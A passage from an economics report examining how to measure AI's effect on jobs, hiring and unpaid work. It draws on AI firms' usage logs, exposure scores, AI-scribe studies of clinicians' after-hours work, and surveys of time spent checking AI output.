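Companies sometimes name AI as the reason for cutting jobs. These statements at least identify a cause, but a total based on them could be too high or too low. Executives may credit AI for cuts that follow weak sales or earlier overhiring, because investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. Some companies also cut staff to pay for data centers and chips. Microsoft announced up to 9,000 job cuts in 2025 while investing heavily in AI, and that spending may explain the layoffs even if no AI system took over the work. Other employers may not mention AI for fear of upsetting their remaining staff or customers.

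Such a layoff total would also miss the main way AI seems to affect young workers, if it does. In the ADP records, companies hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss more. A firm can reduce its junior staff without layoffs by not replacing those who leave.

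## What do the usage logs of AI firms show, and what do they miss?

Usage logs show what people ask AI systems to do, but not whether anyone lost work as a result. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published studies of their own logs. All four found that people use AI for a wide range of work, but their figures for how often people hand over a whole task differ greatly, partly because each firm defines a handover differently.

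### From conversations to statistics

Google's ATLAS covers 14.7 million interactions from April 6 to 19, 2026. They come from the Gemini chatbot, the AI Mode of Google Search, and unpaid use of the Gemini API, the connection through which other software sends requests to Google's models. Suppose the paralegal asked the chatbot to draft a lease. Google's software would process her request as follows:

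1. It deletes names, contact details, financial records and other identifying information, and replaces the log's internal identifiers with random ones.
2. It classifies the conversation as work or non-work.
3. A Gemini model summarizes the conversation, perhaps as "drafting a commercial lease", and the software discards the full text.
4. A clustering program groups the summary with similar ones, and Gemini describes the group as a whole. The software drops any group with fewer than ten users.
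5. Gemini matches the group to an occupation and one of its O\*NET tasks, or to an ATUS activity if it isn't work.
6. For work, Gemini also labels what the users wanted, such as a finished task or a partial draft.

From the fourth step on, the software labels groups of conversations rather than individual ones. If 100 people ask for leases, and 70 want a draft to rework while 30 want a finished document, the software will probably count all 100 as wanting a draft. If people who hand over whole tasks are a minority in most groups, the published share of automation will be too low. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a group can combine several intentions, and they call this classification preliminary.

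The researchers checked in three ways how well the software matched conversations to tasks and activities. They had Gemini write artificial conversations about known tasks and counted how often the software identified the right task. They also measured how far human raters agreed with each other and with the software, and asked people whether they approved of the software's labels. The software did at least as well as human experts, though it was less certain about detailed tasks than about broad occupational groups. The artificial conversations were probably easier to classify than real ones, because a real user may paste in a paragraph and type only "fix this". People may also approve a plausible label when a different one would fit better.

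### Google's findings about work

Google counts a task as done with AI if at least 25 users worldwide brought it to Gemini during the sample period. By that rule, 29 percent of occupations had no such tasks. In the median occupation among the rest, people used AI for 21 percent of the tasks. People used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 3 percent of occupations, including human resources specialists and software testers. Iscenko and colleagues conclude that use is broad but shallow.

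The 21 percent is based on which tasks met the 25-user rule, not on numbers of workers or working time. Twenty-five people are a tiny part of most occupations, so a task can count even if hardly anybody does it with AI. The rule can also miss tasks that many people do with AI, because the sample is small. AI Mode alone has more than a billion monthly users, and 14.7 million interactions can include at most about one in 70 of them. If Google sampled evenly, a task that 1,000 people brought to its AI would typically have 15 or fewer users in the sample, too few to count.

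Google's rule probably misses a lot, since Bick and colleagues found that over 40 percent of tasks had adoption rates above 20 percent. But their survey covered every company's AI and only the most important tasks in each occupation, which probably explains part of the difference.

Google's label for full delegation is "task automation", which means asking AI to carry out the core of a task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. The other four labels are partial drafting, reviewing, developing ideas and looking up information. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, fewer than 10 percent of conversations sought automation. In routine cognitive work, which follows explicit rules, more than a quarter did. Non-routine cognitive work makes up 65 percent of work interactions and routine cognitive work about 21 percent, so a rough overall figure is:

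share seeking automation ≈ 0.65 × 10 percent + 0.21 × 25 percent ≈ 12 percent

### Anthropic's larger figure

In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot website, as automated. The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025. Anthropic counts single instructions and rounds of correction as automation, and counts working on a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning from it as augmentation.

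Much of the gap between 12 and 45 percent may come from these definitions. If the paralegal asks for a lease in one message and then spends an hour rewriting it in Word, Anthropic would count the conversation as automation because she gave a single instruction. Google would probably count it as partial drafting because the lease needed heavy editing. Neither label shows whether her junior colleague would otherwise have written it. Anthropic's figure also includes personal conversations, while Google's covers only work.

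The Index does not show a steady rise in automation. The share of Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic counted as augmentation fell from 57 percent in the first report to 47 percent in August 2025. It then rose to 52 percent in November and 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

The automated share of Claude.ai chats is hard to interpret over time because coding has been moving to other products. Suppose half of all chats are about coding, and 70 percent of those are automated, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Automation is then 50 percent overall. If half of the coding chats move to another product, automation on the website falls to 43 percent, even though nobody has changed how they use AI. Anthropic (2026) also reports other changes in the mix between November 2025 and February 2026, with coursework falling from 19 to 12 percent of conversations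 and personal use rising from 35 to 42 percent.

In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai as automated, compared with 77 percent of use by companies that had connected their own software to Claude. By February 2026 the automated share of this business use had fallen sharply. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had come to make up a large part of the business traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately. The fall may therefore reflect how Anthropic's records divide up the work more than any change in how businesses use AI.

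The latest Index, from June 2026, compares products. When people had Claude write a blog post or article in a chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human message. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when asking for the same kinds of output. A researcher who followed only chats would miss much of this delegation.

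### OpenAI, Microsoft and the scientists

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, covers consumer accounts up to mid-2025. It found that 27 percent of messages were about work by June of that year. In 56 percent of the work messages, people wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as text or code, rather than inform or advise them. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied.

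| Firm | Share of use that is for work | Closest measure of handing over a task |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 14% of chats | About 12% of work interactions, calculated above |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 27% of messages | 56% of work messages ask for some output |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | 46% in February 2026 | 45% of all conversations in November 2025 |

The differences in the share of work use are much too large to be sampling error. Google's AI Mode reaches people who are searching the web for anything, while Claude has many programmers among its customers. A person may also use one company's product at home and another's at the office, and no firm can combine the two sets of logs.

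*Working with AI* (2025), by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot and recorded the user's goal separately from what the AI did. This makes the data more useful for studying substitution. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is training someone to use it. If AI replaces anyone here, it is the help desk worker, not the person printing. A log with one label per conversation would attribute the use to only one of these jobs. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap.

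In November 2026, within a day of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of how scientists use AI. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) found that data analysis was the most common use across 207,000 research sessions. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results. OpenAI followed 1,819 academics on a special plan and averaged across people, while Anthropic counted sessions on consumer plans, including Claude Code. A single data analysis session could also contain dozens of messages.

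Anthropic compared Claude's use in research with how scientists spend their time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions, 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions and an estimated 27.6 percent of researchers' time. Its share of sessions was therefore only 1.2 times its share of researchers' time in ordinary Claude sessions and 1.7 times in Claude Code. Without the time estimate, the session shares would suggest a much stronger preference for using AI on data analysis.

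### An exposure score from actual use

Anthropic also uses its logs to score occupations. Its measure, called observed exposure, counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as possible with a language model and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated tasks count in full and augmented ones count half. Anthropic then averages over all of the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. For a clerk who spends 20 hours a week on an automated task, 10 on an augmented one and 10 on work without AI:

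observed exposure = (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0) ÷ 40 = 0.63

If Anthropic's software labeled the 20-hour task as augmentation instead, the score would fall to 0.38. Any error in the automation labels therefore affects the score, as well as other studies that use those labels, including the ranking of occupations by automated use from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers have a score of zero. Claude covers 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with the 94 percent that would be possible according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, a task that a language model could speed up but that had not appeared in Claude's logs.

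Anthropic's economists used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose exposure score was zero. The gap had hardly changed since late 2022. They estimate that this comparison could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point. A quarter of the US workforce is about 42 million people, so AI could have put up to roughly 400,000 of them out of work without showing up in this comparison.

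The results for hiring are closer to the payroll findings. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Some of the young people who didn't get these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other work or returned to school.

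Later work also mostly finds no effect on employment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an update by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. He still found no effect on unemployment in jobs exposed to AI, but said his assessment was valid for only 12 months. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, applied Anthropic's usage data to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found slower wage growth where AI use was higher, but no effect on employment.

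### Estimating time from transcripts

Anthropic has also tried to estimate from conversations how much time AI saves, which would avoid relying on workers' memories. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and that people finished about 80 percent faster with it.

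To check the method, the researchers had Claude estimate the length of software tasks for which developers had recorded the real time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates, so Claude could tell long tasks from short ones almost as well as the developers. But the check covered only software work, and only the time it takes without AI.

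The time a task takes with AI is harder to estimate because the transcript ends when the user leaves the chat. If AI cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, the saving is 80 percent. But if the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the result in another program, the task takes 48 minutes and the saving is 47 percent. A task diary would include those 30 minutes.

The original estimates also assumed that Claude succeeded. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) began asking Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded, and found that the success rate fell as tasks got longer. Accounting for failures roughly halved the company's forecast of productivity growth, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Even this correction depends on Claude's own judgment, which can miss errors found after the conversation, since a lawyer who finds an error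 in a contract a week later has no reason to report it in the chat.

### Logs as evidence of substitution

A usage log contains only the request, so a newsletter that replaced a copywriter can look the same as one that nobody would have paid for.

Logs also identify tasks more reliably than jobs. Anthropic surveyed some of its users and linked their answers to their Claude sessions. Managers were 23 percent of the respondents, but only 4 percent of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. A manager who has Claude write a small program therefore appears in the logs under programming. If the manager used to ask a programmer, Claude may be replacing some of the programmer's work, but the log looks the same as when a programmer uses Claude to work faster.

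The same survey came closer to measuring substitution by asking about money. Twenty-seven percent of respondents said AI had saved them the cost of services they would otherwise have had to buy. The respondents were unusually heavy users of AI, and their answers don't show how much work the providers lost. But the answers do identify paid work that AI replaced, which Anthropic could not have learned from the conversations alone.

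Substitution is probably most common in the products that public logs cover least. Besides paid API use and office software, ATLAS leaves out Google's AI products for large companies and Antigravity, its coding tool. Suppose that all the excluded products made up 20 percent of all work use and that 77 percent of it was automated, as Anthropic found for its business customers in 2025. The overall share would be double the earlier estimate:

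automation share = 0.8 × 12 percent + 0.2 × 77 percent = 25 percent

The two firms' definitions differ, so this only illustrates how much the missing products could matter. Iscenko and colleagues say that their data don't support claims of imminent mass automation of office work. They also say that ATLAS can't show much about whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring, where the payroll data suggest an effect would appear.

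Interviews can fill in some of what the logs leave out. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The sample includes only Claude's customers, and managers may prefer to describe job cuts as slower hiring, but their account matches the payroll evidence that firms are recruiting fewer young workers.

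A company can also compare its AI logs with its staff records. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Over the same period, junior positions became a smaller share of its technical hiring. Data from one company can't show that the agents caused this shift, since a fast-growing firm may want more senior staff for other reasons. Agent hours also aren't equivalent to human hours. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week.

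### Who makes the labels

Google uses Gemini to label Gemini conversations, and Anthropic uses Claude to label Claude conversations. A mistake the model tends to make when answering users could therefore recur when it judges the answer. Changing the labeling model could also shift the results, as it does with exposure scores. The final ATLAS data include neither the conversations nor their individual summaries, so researchers can't use them to relabel the conversations with a better model.

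The firms also choose what to study and publish, and they have a commercial interest in the results. A company may prefer to report large time savings if it sells AI to employers, or to emphasize collaboration if the public is worried about jobs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that published analyses often answer the AI company's questions instead of those of outside researchers. In a pilot that spring, three outside institutions designed studies of Claude usage, Anthropic collected the data, and the institutions analyzed the aggregate results.

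### Logs compared with what users say

People describe their own AI use as more collaborative than it appears in the logs. When Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, 65 percent described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35 percent as automation, compared with 47 and 49 percent in Claude's logs at the time. The two groups may have differed, since the interviewees came from paid research panels and could be thinking of any AI product. Anthropic adds that users may edit Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make their conversations look more automated than their work is. Some people may also overstate their own part in the work.

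In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 people with logs donated by 24 people, without linking answers to individual logs. Both groups used ChatGPT for similar lengths of time, but the survey respondents were far more likely to describe their typical request as paragraph-length, while the logs contained many more one-line requests. The logs covered a median of four broad kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. The samples are tiny, but the result suggests that people forget many short requests, as they do in diaries.

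Anthropic's linked survey is much larger, with about 9,700 respondents, and it matches each person's answers to up to 20 of their own sessions. Respondents said that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed exposure of their occupation suggested. Anthropic takes this to mean that people use AI for more than its logs record. But the question asked what AI could do entirely on its own, not what people had used it for, so a respondent could truthfully answer "most of my tasks" and still do all of them without AI.

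## Which methods can detect unpaid shadow work?

Shadow work, such as a paralegal's unpaid evening spent checking AI drafts, appears only in records that cover both paid and unpaid time. Time diaries cover both, and time stamps in office software do so to some extent.

### What counts as shadow work

The social critic Ivan Illich named the idea in *Shadow Work* (1981). He meant the unpaid work that an industrial economy requires of people so that they can hold jobs and use what they buy, including commuting, shopping, most housework and studying for exams. He distinguished it from subsistence work, such as growing your own food. In a 2015 book with the same title, the writer Craig Lambert applied the term to services that customers now perform themselves, such as booking flights and scanning groceries.

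Illich's shadow work is hard to measure because identifying it depends on a judgment about which work the economy forces on people. The economist Margaret Reid had proposed a simpler test in 1934, which counts an activity as unpaid production if you could pay someone else to do it. Iscenko and colleagues use her test to sort ATUS activities. Cooking, shopping and childcare pass, while sleeping and watching a film fail. Commuting and exam revision also fail because nobody can do them for you, although Illich counted both as shadow work.

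Reid's test doesn't separate paid time from unpaid time. Drafting a contract passes the test at both 3 p.m. and 11 p.m., so researchers also need to know whether anyone paid for the hour. AI could change the amount of shadow work in three places.

| Shadow work | What can detect it | Why payroll data miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Job tasks off the clock | Software time stamps, and diaries that record the time and place of work | A salary stays the same however late someone works |
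| Services that customers now do themselves | Time diaries, and partly browsing records | Customers are not on the payroll |
| Checking and repairing AI output | Task diaries from both the sender and the recipient | The work changes neither headcount nor pay |

Most checking of AI output takes place in paid hours, but employers rarely record it as a cost of using AI. It can also spill over into the evening, as it does for the paralegal.

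### Doctors' after-hours record-keeping

Evening work at home is easy to find in an ATUS diary, but the survey has too few diaries to track it. Suppose that 10 percent of employed people do some job work at home on a weekday evening, for 90 minutes on average and with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Across all workers, the average is then 9 minutes and the standard deviation 33. The earlier comparison of 450 diaries from exposed occupations with 1,350 others gives:

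smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 33 minutes × √(1/450 + 1/1,350 + 1/450 + 1/1,350) ≈ 7 minutes

Evening work in exposed jobs would have to rise by nearly 80 percent, relative to other jobs, before the survey would usually detect it.

Medicine has better data, because the software that holds patients' records also logs when doctors use it. Record-keeping is a well-known cause of unpaid evening work. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* cites a national survey in which 77 percent of clinicians said excessive documentation led to longer clinic hours or work at home. Many hospitals have now bought AI scribes, which record the conversation with a patient and draft the note for the doctor to review, so medicine is one of the most likely places for AI to be reducing off-the-clock work.

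*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), the largest study, found little change in record work outside scheduled hours. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Before adoption, both groups spent about 3.5 hours on records outside their scheduled hours for every eight hours of appointments. With the scribe, documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments, but record work outside scheduled hours fell by only 3 minutes, with a margin of error from a 7-minute fall to a slight rise. Given that margin, the study could usually detect a change of about 5 minutes, so the average effect on after-hours work was probably small.

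Total time on records fell by 13 minutes, less than the drop in documentation time alone. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the saving for other record work, such as checking notes for accuracy and answering patients' messages. The clinicians also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

The researchers found a significant fall in after-hours work when they left out either of two hospital systems or used a different statistical technique, but not in their main analysis. Women's after-hours work fell by about 6 minutes while men's hardly changed. At four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

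Randomized trials avoid that problem but are much smaller. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. After the researchers removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations, after-hours work fell by about 11 minutes, with a margin of error that extended to zero. Scaling everyone's time to an eight-hour day had produced the extreme values. For example, a doctor who sees patients for one hour and then spends two hours on records would score 16 hours of after-hours work. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial with 238 doctors, one scribe cut time on notes by 9.5 percent and another made no significant difference, so results for one product may not hold for another.

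Clinicians report larger time savings from AI scribes than time stamps show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, time stamps showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, yet most clinicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic. The time stamps covered only the heaviest users of the scribe, who probably saved the most, so the true gap may be wider. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. After-hours documentation fell by an average of 0.9 hours, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout*, but the study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the drop the scribe caused.

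I.M. Matters (2025), an American College of Physicians magazine, describes a Massachusetts program in which AI drafted the notes and a human scribe reviewed and finished them. Doctors' after-hours work rose 32 percent by the tenth day but was down 42 percent by the fiftieth. Some of their evening work had probably become the scribes' paid work, which would appear in payroll data.

The two American definitions of after-hours work also differ. Rotenstein and colleagues count any work in the medical record outside scheduled hours or on days without appointments, while the Massachusetts researchers count work between 5:30 p.m. and 7 a.m. and on weekends and holidays. A doctor who finishes notes on a Wednesday morning set aside for paperwork is working after hours only by the first definition. Under either definition, software can show when people worked but not whether they were paid for that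 time.

### Services that move to customers

When a bank replaces its phone line with a chatbot, payroll data show fewer call-center workers but not the half hour that each customer now spends explaining the problem to the chatbot. The economist Diane Coyle argues that statistics leave out much of the value that technology creates or destroys because nobody pays for it. Coyle (2024) adds that the frictions of digital services take up a growing part of daily life.

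Moving work into the home can also make an economy look less productive than it is, because official statistics measure paid work much better than unpaid work (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026, *AI, household time, and productivity*). Suppose people in a small economy work 100 paid hours and produce $8,040, including $200 from the two hours a tax preparer spends on one customer's return. If the customer instead does the return at home with AI in an hour, and the preparer doesn't replace the lost work, measured output per paid hour falls from $80.40 to $80, even though the return took half as long.

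| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paid output | $8,040 | $7,840 |
| Paid hours | 100 | 98 |
| Measured output per hour | $80.40 | $80.00 |
| Total hours spent on the tax return | 2 | 1 |

The tax return took half as long, yet both output and measured productivity fell. If the preparer had produced less per hour than the average worker, measured productivity would have risen. The effect could become large because more people now work in services that households could do for themselves. Coyle and colleagues report that eight categories of such work, including childcare and food services, grew from about 11 percent of US non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025.

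Google's ATLAS offers the most detailed evidence on which unpaid tasks people bring to AI. Iscenko and colleagues matched non-work conversations to ATUS activities, then divided each activity's share of American conversations by its share of Americans' time outside work and sleep.

| Activity | Share of conversations compared with share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | Almost 20 times as large |
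| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 times |
| Education | 5.8 times |
| Consumer purchases | Nearly 3 times |
| Eating and drinking | About one-eighteenth |

If dealing with government took 0.1 percent of people's time, 2 percent of conversations would be enough to produce a ratio of 20. The ratio also compares a number of conversations with a number of minutes, and a conversation may last two minutes. Part of the ratio may also come from how activities are coded. The most common government topics in ATLAS were licenses and paying taxes, fines or fees, but an ATUS coder would record doing a tax return at home under household financial management, so the conversations might count toward government services while the hours did not.

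Nearly half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside nine-to-five hours. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that people are getting help when offices are closed, but these conversations are more concentrated in office hours than they would be by chance. Office hours cover only 40 of the roughly 112 hours a week that people are awake, so 64 percent of the conversations would fall outside them if people asked questions at random times.

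A high ratio also doesn't show whether AI added unpaid work. Someone who asks Gemini about a visa form might otherwise have hired a lawyer, spent an evening on the government's website, or given up. In the first case, work has moved into the household. In the second, AI has reduced the household's unpaid work.

All of this evidence has links to Google, which employs the ATLAS researchers. One of them, Mihai Codreanu, wrote the essay on household productivity with Coyle and Arthur Turrell. Coyle also reviewed ATLAS and wrote a guest comment in it, and the ATLAS researchers thank Turrell for contributing. The essay is therefore not independent support for the ATLAS findings. It also describes use for government tasks as "several orders of magnitudes" above people's time use, although a factor of twenty is little more than one order of magnitude.

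Blank and colleagues use independent data, browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. They had an AI model classify the 160,000 most visited websites as productive, leisure or mixed. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, the researchers predicted adoption from browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions ChatGPT could perform were more likely to adopt it later.

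One study estimates that ChatGPT adoption raised leisure browsing to about 4.5 times its previous level, while time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, stayed the same. Because households that spend more time online normally do more productive browsing too, the study infers that each productive minute achieved more, and concludes that AI roughly doubled the efficiency of unpaid online tasks.

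Even on their own figures, though, minutes of unpaid online work did not fall, so the extra leisure must have replaced something the home computers didn't record. A full-day diary would show what that was.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In late 2024, ChatGPT took up 0.4 percent of all browsing time, and 16.3 percent of households had ever used it. If adopters browsed roughly as much as others, ChatGPT took up about 2.5 percent of their browsing time. Schooling may explain part of the result. The websites that predicted adoption included Quizlet, a study tool, and Edgenuity, an online school platform. A household with a child learning at home in 2021 would have had a high score. By 2024 that child might have been back in a classroom or finished with school, leaving more leisure browsing whether or not anyone used ChatGPT. The researchers compare households of similar age,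 income and region and adjust for their broad mix of browsing, but this may not fully remove the effect of schooling.

### The value of 30 minutes a week

Iscenko and colleagues estimate that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes a week on unpaid household work, the gain would be worth about $100 billion a year. They value an hour at $12.02, the wage that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for household work. Elsewhere they value a smaller saving at $56 per person and $14.9 billion nationally, which implies about 266 million adults. The same inputs give a lower figure for 30 minutes:

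266 million adults × 0.5 hours × 52 weeks × $12.02 ≈ $83 billion

The total would reach $100 billion only if an hour were worth about $14.50, or if around 320 million people saved the half hour, which is nearly the whole population, including children.

The more important problem is that the calculation assumes the saving and uses none of the 14.7 million interactions in ATLAS. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that no definitive data exist on how much time AI saves at home, so they consider scenarios in which it saves 0.5 to 5 percent of the 17.8 hours a week that Americans spend on such tasks. The resulting values range from $15 billion to $149 billion. The average also covers every adult, so if only half of them used AI at home, each user would need to save an hour.

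PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026), a report with Meta, which makes AI products, gives a much higher estimate. PwC assumes that AI cuts the time spent on the household activities it supports by 18 to 42 percent, and adds costs that households avoid. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about what AI can save.

The ATUS could test the assumption. Thirty minutes a week is 4.3 minutes a day. If unpaid household work has a standard deviation of about 150 minutes a day, the survey's 6,100 diaries a year give:

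smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 150 minutes × √(1/6,100 + 1/6,100) ≈ 7.6 minutes

Comparing one year of data before with one year after would miss the 4.3-minute saving. Using three years on each side would lower the detection threshold to 4.4 minutes, still slightly too high. Coyle and colleagues note that time spent on most detailed activities shifted by only about five minutes over the two decades to 2024, so a fall of 4.3 minutes in a few years would stand out. It could still have other causes, such as the growth of grocery delivery.

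### Checking and repairing AI output

The Work AI Institute, part of the workplace software company Glean, has tried to count the hours people spend making AI output usable. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on computers. The workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they also spent 6.4 hours a week on the following:

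- 2.3 hours giving AI tools information they lacked
- 2.2 hours checking output
- 1.7 hours working out what had gone wrong and trying again
- 0.2 hours on other tasks, such as cleaning up after AI

If the workers had not already subtracted the 6.4 hours when they estimated their savings, the net gain would be 4.6 hours.

The total looks high for the workforce as a whole. Figures from the Real-Time Population Survey imply that the average American who uses AI at work spends about 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week using it, including all productive use. The index covers heavier users and more technology workers, and it relies on recall. It also counts checking that would happen without AI. The paralegal already checked her junior colleague's drafts, so only the extra checking time is due to AI. Hinds and colleagues attribute much of the burden to tools that lack information about the company using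 them, a problem that Glean sells software to solve.

People can avoid this work by leaving it to whoever receives the output. In the index, 41 percent of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp use the term "workslop" for output that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. In their 2025 survey of 1,150 American employees, 40 percent said they had received some in the previous month and estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

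In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), about 19 percent of respondents (187 people) described colleagues who skipped the review and left them to verify claims, cut excess text or redo the task. A few objected to emails that came with a warning to check the contents for accuracy, and one described the sender as "subcontracting the work to ME". The 19 percent includes only people who raised the problem, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

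Repair work can also hold up everybody else. *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how AI can make the average task faster and the workflow slower when errors escape review and need correcting later. Suppose a manager receives a document every 30 minutes on average, at random times, and each takes 25 minutes. With AI, nine documents out of ten take 10 minutes, but the tenth contains a hidden error and takes two hours. The average falls to 21 minutes. A standard formula for queues gives the time each document waits:

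average wait = average of (handling time²) ÷ (2 × 30 minutes × share of the manager's time that is free)

The wait is 625 ÷ (60 × 0.167) ≈ 63 minutes without AI and 1,530 ÷ (60 × 0.3) = 85 minutes with it. A manager with a longer queue at 5 p.m. has more reason to take some of the work home.

Lijo calculates how a worker's trust in AI moves time from one person to another. In the model, a worker needs an average of 5 minutes to find an error that is there, and decides how long to check based on how often AI seems to make mistakes. A worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are checks less and appears to save about 12 minutes per task. The errors that get through cost other people more than that. Counting everyone's time, the loss is:

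5 minutes × (10 − 1 − ln 10) ≈ 33.5 minutes per task

The numbers depend on the assumptions, including a loss of ten hours for each error that escapes. Lijo tested the basic pattern on an AI model that reviewed briefs containing nine figures. When he told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none before. The test didn't include human reviewers, but it illustrates why a diary that stops when the sender presses "send" would record careless work as the fastest.

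### What a diary would need to record

Household appliances raised the same question of whether a technology removes unpaid work or adds to it. The Noosphere's *Time Doesn't Trickle Down Either* quotes the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who argued that these machines reorganized housework without saving the average housewife's labor. Families came to expect cleaner clothes, for example. The essay also cites time-use data showing that American women aged 18 to 64 did about six fewer hours of domestic and care work a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by the early 2000s, while men did more. Washing machine sales could not have shown these changes in hours, and counts of AI conversations can't show them either.

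The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI adds or removes unpaid work. AI scribes have removed at most a little of doctors' after-hours work. AI has clearly created checking and repair work, though some of it replaces the checking of human drafts. For households, the effect depends on what people would have done without AI.

| Without AI, the person would have | Effect on the household's unpaid time |
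|---|---|
| Done the task alone, more slowly | Falls |
| Done the task alone, more quickly | Rises |
| Paid someone to do it | Rises |
| Left it undone | Rises, in return for something new |

Small differences in these proportions can reverse the result. Suppose a group of households does 100 tasks with AI, each taking 20 minutes. Fifty would have taken 45 minutes without AI, 20 would have gone to a paid professional, and 30 would not have happened:

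50 × (20 − 45) + 20 × 20 + 30 × 20 = −250 minutes

If 40 tasks would have taken 45 minutes each and 30 would have gone to a professional, the total rises by 200 minutes. A usage log would be identical in both cases.

A diary of unpaid work would need to record whether the person used AI for each activity, what they would otherwise have done, and any time they later spent correcting the result. It would also need to record secondary activities and tasks that take only a few minutes, which the ATUS mostly misses. The minimal task diary described earlier already covers job tasks, including whether they were done during paid hours. The questions that BLS plans to add to the ATUS in 2027 could show which activities involved AI, depending on their wording.

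People may be as bad at judging what they would have done without AI as they are at estimating the time it saves. Researchers could avoid relying on their answers by giving an AI subscription to randomly chosen households and comparing their diaries with those of households still waiting for one. If they followed only household paperwork and bills, with the 43-minute standard deviation used earlier for the ATUS, detecting a saving of 4.3 minutes a day would take:

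2 × (2.8 × 43 ÷ 4.3)² ≈ 1,570 diary days in each group

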